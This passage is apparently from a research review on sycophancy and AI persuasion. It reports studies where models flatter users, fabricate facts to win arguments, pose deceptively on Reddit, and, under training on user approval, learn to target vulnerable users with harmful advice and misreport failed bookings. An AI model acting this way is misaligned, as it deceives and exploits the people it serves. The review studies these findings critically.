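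For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their replies to the test messages, and the copies rewarded for the opposites did so in 36.9%. This gap of 2.95 points was up from 0.34 points after ten steps. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost six points.

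About a third of the average gap came from the opposite rubrics, which made the model less agreeable than a neutral rubric did. Rewarding the pleasant values added only about two points. When the researchers picked another 20 values at random, some of the gaps were reversed. So training with a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but the researchers had to do some searching to find rubrics that reliably did.

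### Adding a profile

Neither human ratings nor rubrics require the model to know anything about the particular user. In the last experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the SycoDrift messages, preceded by different kinds of background text. The long texts reached 32,000 tokens.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
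| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then long math and science questions | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | little change |
| Long math and science questions only | −1.45 |

A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase didn't come from merely having a profile. But a conversation with somebody else raised agreement, which suggests that personal talk can have this effect even when it is about someone other than the user.

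The profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The differences between models were far larger. Without any background, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so someone worried about flattery would gain more by changing models than by switching off the memory.

The user's tone also mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who sounded open to it. This doesn't require stored data, because one message can be enough to reveal that its author doesn't want an argument.

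These figures don't predict how often a chatbot with a memory will flatter its users. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, and they wrote every message to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. Real profiles are less complete, and many real requests, such as those for recipes, give a model little to agree with.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked a study chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then had five models answer ten questions adapted from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged that all ten posters were in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic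 if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

The models answered without any context, given a student's conversations, or given a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
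| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The conflicts came from Reddit and hadn't happened to these students, so nothing in a student's history could show that the student had been in the right. The 45-point jump is therefore hard to defend as good personalization.

It is less clear that the knowledge itself caused the sycophancy. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, but the raw conversations didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. A model told to personalize its answer may take that to mean it should be nice.

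Two other results also suggest that knowledge of the user isn't the cause of the sycophancy. Random conversations without personal details made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable. The 15-point figure, for Llama 4 Scout, is uncertain because more than half of these conversations made it produce gibberish, and the researchers excluded them. In the two models the researchers checked, agreement didn't depend on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

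The results were different for political views. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their own politics. Access to the conversations didn't change the ratings on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its answers moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it couldn't infer them at all.

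Jain and colleagues call this *perspective sycophancy*, but it may not be a fault. The task was to suggest one policy the government could adopt, and a policy that a conservative student likes isn't a wrong answer. The answer would be sycophantic if the student had asked for the strongest objections to her own view and the model had softened them.

### Advisers and opponents

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (March 2026), Kelley and Riedl reported that a user profile can even make a model more willing to challenge its user. They assessed the warmth of a reply separately from its substance. Nine models answered questions with and without a randomly generated profile, and another model compared the two replies. If the profile made no difference, each version would win half the time.

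When people asked for personal advice, the reply with the profile was more emotionally validating than the reply without it in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The models used the profile to offer a different diagnosis. For example, a model might tell a student who says he is lazy that, given how anxious he is, the problem sounds more like fear of failing.

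When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the profile again made replies warmer, but it had no consistent effect on whom the models blamed. In debates, the profile made the models concede more. After a user wrote "I strongly disagree with your argument", the reply with the profile was more open in 73% of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role. An adviser should diagnose problems, and a profile of the user helps with that. A debating partner is more like a peer, and knowing about a peer makes it harder to disagree with them. This is plausible, but they never had a model answer the same question in both roles. The advice and debate tasks differed in their questions, prompts and judging criteria, so any of these could explain the contrast.

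Being persuaded by an opponent isn't always a fault. In ten-round debates between two copies of a Qwen model, the defender abandoned its position significantly more often when a profile was combined with a challenger who argued from made-up personal experience, but not with a profile alone. The defender couldn't know that the experience was made up, and a person might reasonably give some weight to a nurse's account of her own hospital.

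### Does the model misread what people want?

Suppose Dana's chatbot has information about the fee and still tells her the plan is wonderful. It may have taken her request for an assessment as a request for comfort. Or it may have correctly predicted that praise would please her, and offered it because its training rewarded pleasing people. A more accurate model of Dana would correct the misunderstanding but not the trained tendency to please.

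Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that misreading the user leads to sycophancy. Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, starts by asking a model for its three best guesses about the user's state of mind, with a probability for each. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved-parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed at the signs and 30% that they wanted justification.

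For questions about personal conflicts and dilemmas, the most common two-word phrase in these guesses was "seeking validation". For ordinary chat logs, the guesses were mostly about creative writing.

They also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information or is right. Scores from the largest models matched people's judgments moderately well. When a model gave a user a high score for wanting emotional support, it also tended to write a more validating reply (a correlation of 0.62).

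To test whether the assumptions affect the replies, the researchers trained linear probes to read these scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Replies became more validating when the researchers raised the estimate that a user wanted support or validation, and less validating when they lowered it or steered toward a user who wants information or practical help. Steering directly against sycophancy also worked, but it cut a standard measure of answer quality by more than half in the worst case, compared with about a tenth for steering the assumptions.

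Steering a model to treat the user as wanting objectivity made its replies more evasive rather than less, perhaps because an "objective" answer sets out both sides without giving a verdict such as "yes, you were rude". Cheng and colleagues also warn that their probes may have detected wording that correlates with an assumption rather than the assumption itself.

### What people expect from a machine

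None of this shows that the assumptions are mistaken. To test whether they are, Cheng and colleagues asked crowdworkers about questions like those on the Reddit forum. One group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. The other group imagined a human listener and said what kind of support the person asking was mainly seeking.

For messages that hint at a wish for reassurance, 94% of answers in the human condition were emotional support or encouragement, compared with 58% in the AI condition. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The researchers conclude that models have learned from human conversations what people want from each other and haven't adjusted for what people want from a machine.

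The difference is real, but it is weaker evidence of misreading than it seems. Even in the AI condition, more than half of the answers were comfort or encouragement, so a chatbot that guessed "validation" would have been right more often than not. The two groups also answered different questions. People may expect facts from a computer but want comfort, and the researchers acknowledge that stated expectations may not match what people prefer.

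They also applied the nine scales to eight very long conversations from six people who had suffered serious harm in delusional spirals with chatbots. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to the assumptions associated with sycophancy. The rising scores could reflect a growing error, or they could be accurate if these people really were looking for more and more support. If they were accurate, improving the models' estimates wouldn't have protected these people.

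### Letting a premise pass

A chatbot can also fully understand what someone wants and still misjudge how far to trust what they say. Suppose Dana asks, "What should I do with the $30 a day the cart will make?" A chatbot that recommends a savings account gives her the information she wants, but her question assumes that the cart will make $30 a day.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979), the philosopher David Lewis describes how such premises get into a conversation. He compares what people are taking for granted at any moment to the score in a baseball game, which determines which moves are allowed. If a batter walks to first base after only three balls, the count doesn't change to four to make him right, but in conversation the score usually does change. If someone says out of the blue "All Fred's children are asleep", everyone starts taking it for granted that Fred has children.

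Lewis calls this the rule of *accommodation*. If a remark needs a presupposition to be acceptable, and nobody was presupposing it yet, then within certain limits the presupposition comes into existence as soon as someone makes the remark. Anyone can prevent this by objecting, as in Lewis's example "But France has three kings!"

Accommodation saves time, since nobody wants to establish that Fred has children before hearing that they are asleep. It becomes dangerous when the listener has reason to object but keeps quiet. Let p be Dana's mistaken belief that "the cart will make $30 a day". If the chatbot answers her question without commenting on p, she can reasonably conclude that it accepts p too. She then believes that p is common ground, or B(Dana, M(Dana, chatbot, p)).

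People have some protection against this because they practice *epistemic vigilance*, which means they check whether a speaker and a claim deserve to be believed. Language models seem less vigilant. Earlier work by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, as summarized by Cheng and colleagues, found that models treat the user as a reliable source by default, and that prompting them to drop this assumption made them less sycophantic.

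The work on assumptions uses a set of medical questions with false beliefs about cancer built into them. In one, the wife of a man with early-stage rectal cancer asks about travel after "his colostomy surgery". Gemini scored her 0.9 both for wanting information and for wanting objectivity, which seems right. But it also gave her the top score of 1.0 for being right, and called her false premise completely reasonable.

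This may be why steering did so little for factual errors and for the cancer questions. A model that already assumes the user wants facts won't improve much if steering strengthens that assumption. To answer the cancer questions correctly, it has to detect the false premise, which requires some knowledge of oncology.

### When pleasing people is the aim

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the strongest evidence for the other explanation, that a system can model its users accurately and still be optimizing for the wrong goal. The update's training included a reward for thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

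OpenAI's longer account describes how the update got through testing. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. Two days after completing the rollout, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and later withdrew the update.

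Judging by the trial, the model gave users what they liked, and nothing in this account suggests that it misunderstood them. OpenAI responded by treating such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when users' ratings are good.

Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern in a more controlled comparison, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. All four did about equally well on neutral exam questions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was still right at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the extremely sycophantic version.

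They then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of the four versions. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. They rated its respectfulness at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the extreme flatterer. The flatterers didn't do significantly better than the ordinary model, perhaps because that model was already fairly sycophantic.

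Naveed and Fain don't claim that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and they measured accuracy in a separate test. They also couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. That version was told to remain respectful, but people found it less respectful than the others. A more tactful version might close much of the gap.

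The flattery also did no measurable harm in their experiments. People changed their minds at similar rates with every version, and in a second study with 198 people, emails improved by similar amounts whichever version gave the feedback. People who talked to the objective version lost confidence in their opinion more often than those who talked to the ordinary model (14% of discussions compared with 4%), though that may not be a bad thing when the question is contested.

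### Effects on judgment and relationships

Researchers have measured clearer harm in advice about other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In one example, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans unfortunate.

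The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received sycophantic replies with the rest.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
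|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing or changing one's own behavior. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got the critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

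People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more willing to come back. Neither changing the tone from warm to machine-like nor telling people that the reply came from an AI protected them. They trusted the AI less than a human adviser, but it swayed them just as much. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

These effects are large and well replicated, but the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much came from criticism making them more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues say neutral replies were hard to write because people often took them as mild approval.

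Another weakness of the live chats is that nobody established who had been in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology, in which case a chatbot that backed them would have been right to do so and, by the standard of SycoDrift, not sycophantic. The experiments with imagined conflicts don't have this problem, but the friendship at stake in them was only a stranger's. All three also measured intentions shortly after a single exchange, and people don't always follow through on their intention to apologize or not.

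### Misreading or pleasing?

The steering experiments can't show which of the two explanations is right. If training has taught a chatbot to please people, lowering its estimate of how likely Dana is to want praise will also reduce the praise, because candor is now its best guess at what will please her. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know whether the original estimate was accurate.

Misreading best explains why models comfort people who wanted an answer, and the crowdworkers' expectations suggest that this happens to a fair number of them. Weak vigilance explains the replies to the cancer questions, where the model seems to have understood what the user wanted but trusted her premise.

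A tendency to please users explains cases in which models agree more when they estimate the user more accurately. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, models conceded more to invented people whose profiles suggested that they liked validation. In SycoDrift, models agreed most with people who sounded least willing to hear an objection. These models were apparently reading the user correctly. The ratings in the *Science* experiments show why training on approval would encourage this behavior, but they don't show how any particular model acquired it.

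Some results fit neither explanation. Agreement also rose after a conversation with a different person, and in some models after random text with no person in it. Perhaps a friendly exchange tends to stay friendly, whoever the user is.

The two faults can also reinforce each other. If thumbs-up clicks come mostly from people who enjoyed being praised, training on those clicks could teach a model that everyone wants praise, including the people who asked for an assessment and left annoyed without rating the response.

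A fairly simple experiment could separate them. Researchers could ask people before a chat whether they want an honest assessment or encouragement, read the model's estimate of that preference, and then grade its replies to false claims. If the model leaves false claims uncorrected mainly when it has wrongly estimated that the person wants encouragement, the user model needs fixing. If it has correctly recorded that Dana wants an honest assessment and has the information about the fee, but still tells her the plan is wonderful, a more accurate model of Dana won't help.

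## Does modeling a person's mind make a model better at persuading or manipulating them?

Suppose a company that leases coffee carts uses a chatbot to get Dana to sign a lease. The chatbot could use arguments that work on almost anyone, such as stories of successful carts. It could use something it has inferred about her, such as her belief that $150 a day covers all her costs. Or it might flatter anxious customers like Dana and deal honestly with everyone else, because its training rewarded flattering anxious customers.

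Many experiments show that language models can persuade people, but it is much less clear that knowing about a person makes them more persuasive. The best evidence that training can teach a model to single out vulnerable people comes from simulated users.

### A game you can lose by saying too much

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, using a task called MindGames. In this task, a persuader has to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals.

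Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The researchers chose the facts so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose the third.

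In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The table gives a proposal one point for each known effect the target likes and subtracts one for each the target dislikes. The disclosures are from the researchers' example, but the starting scores are invented.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
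| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader loses if it reveals either nothing or everything. Which two facts it should reveal depends on what the target values and already knows. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge on the screen. In the *hidden* condition, it had to find them out by asking.

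The target in the first experiment was a program called a rational bot. It answered questions truthfully and believed any fact it was told about a proposal, but it never volunteered information and ignored all rhetoric. A persuader needed planning theory of mind to persuade it in the hidden condition. In the later experiments, the targets were people.

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
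|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | Person | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Person | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own values | Person | 37% | 54% |

o3 used a description of the bot's mind very well but was very bad at getting one itself. It won 6% of games in the hidden condition, no better than chance, since a persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5%. It asked about the bot's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game and disclosed 5.3 facts. People asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5 facts, close to the two they needed.

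In one game, o3 began by praising a proposal, saying it would speed up development and raise trust. When it later learned that the bot disliked both, it made up effect sizes to rescue its case, but the bot ignored them.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern with an earlier model, o1. On the main task, o1 did worse than people, but it did better than them in a baseline condition that required little inference about the target.

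Moore and colleagues think that people use a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. They acknowledge that o3 might instead struggle to plan several steps ahead or remember what it has learned. It may also have been unprepared for such an unhelpful partner, because people in ordinary conversation volunteer information. People weren't especially good at the game, losing 71% of the hidden games against the bot, although a minority won every game they played.

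Neither study tested a model newer than o3. GPT-5 was good at planning false beliefs in NCP-ExploreToM, but that test gave it all the information it needed, much like the revealed condition, so a newer model might still fail to ask the right questions. A chatbot with a detailed memory of its user from earlier conversations has less need to ask, so the revealed results may be more relevant to it.

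### Persuading people without asking about them

In the second experiment, people played the bot's role as targets. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. When the targets' mental states were hidden, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games, although it asked about the target's mind only 0.4 times per game. Its 17-point lead over human persuaders could be chance (p = 0.10), but its lead when mental states were revealed was statistically significant.

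The researchers also worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden condition, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the bot in just 2% of games.

Judged by the values they had been given, the human targets never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so the result doesn't mean they were gullible. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person might switch to the one the persuader wanted. People also mentioned what they cared about without being asked, so o3 had less to find out for itself.

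Some of o3's methods were less honest. In a game about school lunches, it told a target that a wider menu would waste 15% to 20% of the food. The game's facts covered only the budget, student choice and animal welfare, so o3 had apparently made this up. The target then accepted o3's proposal.

In the third experiment, the targets kept their own values, which they had described in a survey. Showing persuaders some of the survey answers in the revealed condition raised o3's success rate from 43% to 94%. This is the strongest sign in MindGames that knowing a person's mind helps to persuade them.

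The 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers had excluded more than half of all games because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. When they put those games back, o3's improvement was no longer significant, but its lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition was significant.

MindGames therefore separates persuasion from planning theory of mind. A model can persuade people without working out what they think, as it had to with the bot, so success at persuasion is poor evidence of planning theory of mind. A model that lacks this ability may still change people's minds.

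### What a profile adds

MindGames is designed so that the target's beliefs and values determine whether persuasion succeeds. Ordinary arguments may depend on them much less. Large experiments have found that giving a model personal details about its target adds little to its persuasiveness. The idea that such details help a lot drew support from an earlier, much smaller study, published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal details about its opponents.

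In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons. Others were also trained on facts such as age, gender and party, or used those facts to choose their replies.

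| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "be persuasive" | +2.29 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade best (open models) | +2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.50 |

No personalization method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than one generic message.

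Modeling the user may still help with persuasion despite these results. Even the models without personal information could learn about the user from the conversation, which averaged seven turns, because people arguing about politics tend to say what they think and why. The 0.43 points is what a profile added beyond the conversation. A profile might add more when decisive facts, such as how much Dana has in savings, don't come up in conversation.

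The fourth row also involves something like a user model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, a second model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the user's opinion most. This added only 0.63 points on average for models that companies had already trained heavily, but it made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Predicting how someone will react may help a persuader more than having a list of facts about them.

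Two smaller studies report larger benefits from tailoring but can't isolate its effect. *Tailored Truths* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini in debates with 33 people. A version that combined personalization with made-up statistics was more persuasive than a fixed argument written by a person, but the made-up statistics may account for much of the difference.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that adapted to signals from the user's body. People found it more persuasive than a version without the signals, and moved further toward its position. But the chatbot with the signals also had instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it, so the signals may not have mattered. One participant, after learning about the sensing, still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". If the sensing did make the chatbot more persuasive, it might well fail the Openness test.

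### Persuasion by volume

The 2025 experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by making many claims. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than that.

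The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI.

The human persuaders seem to have gained no advantage from reading the other person. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

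Persuading people with many facts can be honest if the facts are accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the 2026 study, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up (a correlation of 0.05), so their epistemic vigilance offered little protection.

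Falsehoods don't seem to be the secret ingredient, however. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

People's ideas about machines may also make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because many people see no point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. This effect depends on the user's partner model, meaning their picture of the machine, rather than on how the machine models the user.

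This kind of persuasion can work even when people know that the AI is trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports on conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, but forbidding it to use evidence and reasoned argument did.

A persuasive argument can still be a bad one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after the conversations that misled them. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

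### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these conversations took place in paid studies, where people had agreed to discuss an assigned topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

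Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

The researchers point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political debate, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. The result doesn't show that hiding an argument's purpose weakens it, because people in the covert group may rarely have mentioned the policy. They would then have seen far less argument than the group that had a whole conversation about it. That limited exposure would itself be reassuring to someone worried about elections.

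The large effects from single conversations also fade. In the 2026 study, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The same study found that Claude Opus 4.6 raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that people were giving away fractions of a pound. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

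Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild. This absence is some evidence against widespread AI persuasion, since many campaigns and governments could use it. But successful covert persuasion is hard to spot, and at least one test has been run on an unsuspecting public. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts reportedly did better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor.

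Covert influence can be strong when people have asked for help and have no firm view yet. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent to work with. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The analysts didn't know this, and they chose the favored option 86% of the time. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

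Dana is more like these analysts than like someone defending a political opinion, because she is asking for advice on something she knows little about. But the agent's preferences were random and unrelated to the person it was advising, so an assistant that someone trusts may be able to steer them without any model of their mind.

### A buyer who hides her preferences

Modeling another mind matters more when the two sides want different things and each is watching the other. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarizes a formal model in which a seller watches a buyer to infer which of two items she prefers. A buyer with theory of mind can predict this inference, so she feigns interest in the item she likes less.

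Suppose the seller starts out thinking that the buyer is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and expects buyers to reach for their favorite 90% of the time. If she reaches for the tea, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.9. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the seller's beliefs have moved:

D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

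If she prefers coffee, all of that movement is in the wrong direction. A seller who also has theory of mind realizes that she might be pretending. In the extreme case, he expects her to reach for the tea just as often whichever drink she prefers, so he learns nothing from it. His estimate stays at 0.5, and D is zero.

In this model, a skeptical seller has a reduced D. Skepticism protects him from being fooled, but he also learns less from honest buyers. Alon found that even higher levels of theory of mind led to something like paranoia, in which agents saw intentions behind random or harmless behavior. This weakens the idea that theory of mind favors defenders over manipulators, because a defender who uses too much of it can harm himself.

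Alon proposes that an agent defend itself by checking whether others behave as it predicts. If they don't, it stops trying to infer their intentions and switches to a fixed policy, such as refusing to cooperate from then on. This deters a more sophisticated agent because it can foresee the punishment. Dana could do something similar by closing the leasing company's chat as soon as its advice stopped making sense to her, without working out why.

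The model shows that conflicting interests and the ability to predict another's inferences can be enough to produce deception. The researchers built both into their agents, so the result can't show whether a language model has either.

### When approval becomes the goal

Training on users' approval can give a model an interest that conflicts with theirs, even if nobody intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then used the new version in the next round.

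| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

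These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

It isn't very surprising that a model learns to do what all its users reward. In the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made most users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. A gameable user's description might make them seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions made them seem independent.

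Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to treat everyone else properly. The calculation below uses invented approval rates to show why this strategy gets more approval.

| | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Harmful reply | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the model is honest with everyone, its average reward is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.892. If it gives everyone the harmful reply, the average falls to 0.116. If it gives the harmful reply only to gameable users, the average is 0.900, the highest of the three. That is only 0.008 more than the average for honesty, and a developer looking at average behavior would see little change, even though every gameable user would get the harmful reply.

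This looks like exploitative belief-tracking, since the model gets a good rating by using a user's weakness, presumably without the user realizing it. But it may not involve much of a user model. The targeting also worked when the descriptions didn't say that the gameable users were gullible, so any cue that reliably separated the two groups may have been enough. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when a certain trigger is present.

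The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. Its justification for the harmful advice was almost always that it was good for the user, sometimes alongside an explicit plan to deceive them. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. They decided that some users would reward harmful advice, and their descriptions made these users easy to recognize. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether their answers were correct. Meta's experiment with hearts and the GPT-4o update also show that training on real users' reactions can make a chatbot worse. In those cases the changes were general, so they don't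 confirm that a model would learn to single out the few users who are vulnerable.

### Why the obvious fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round, but it didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data.

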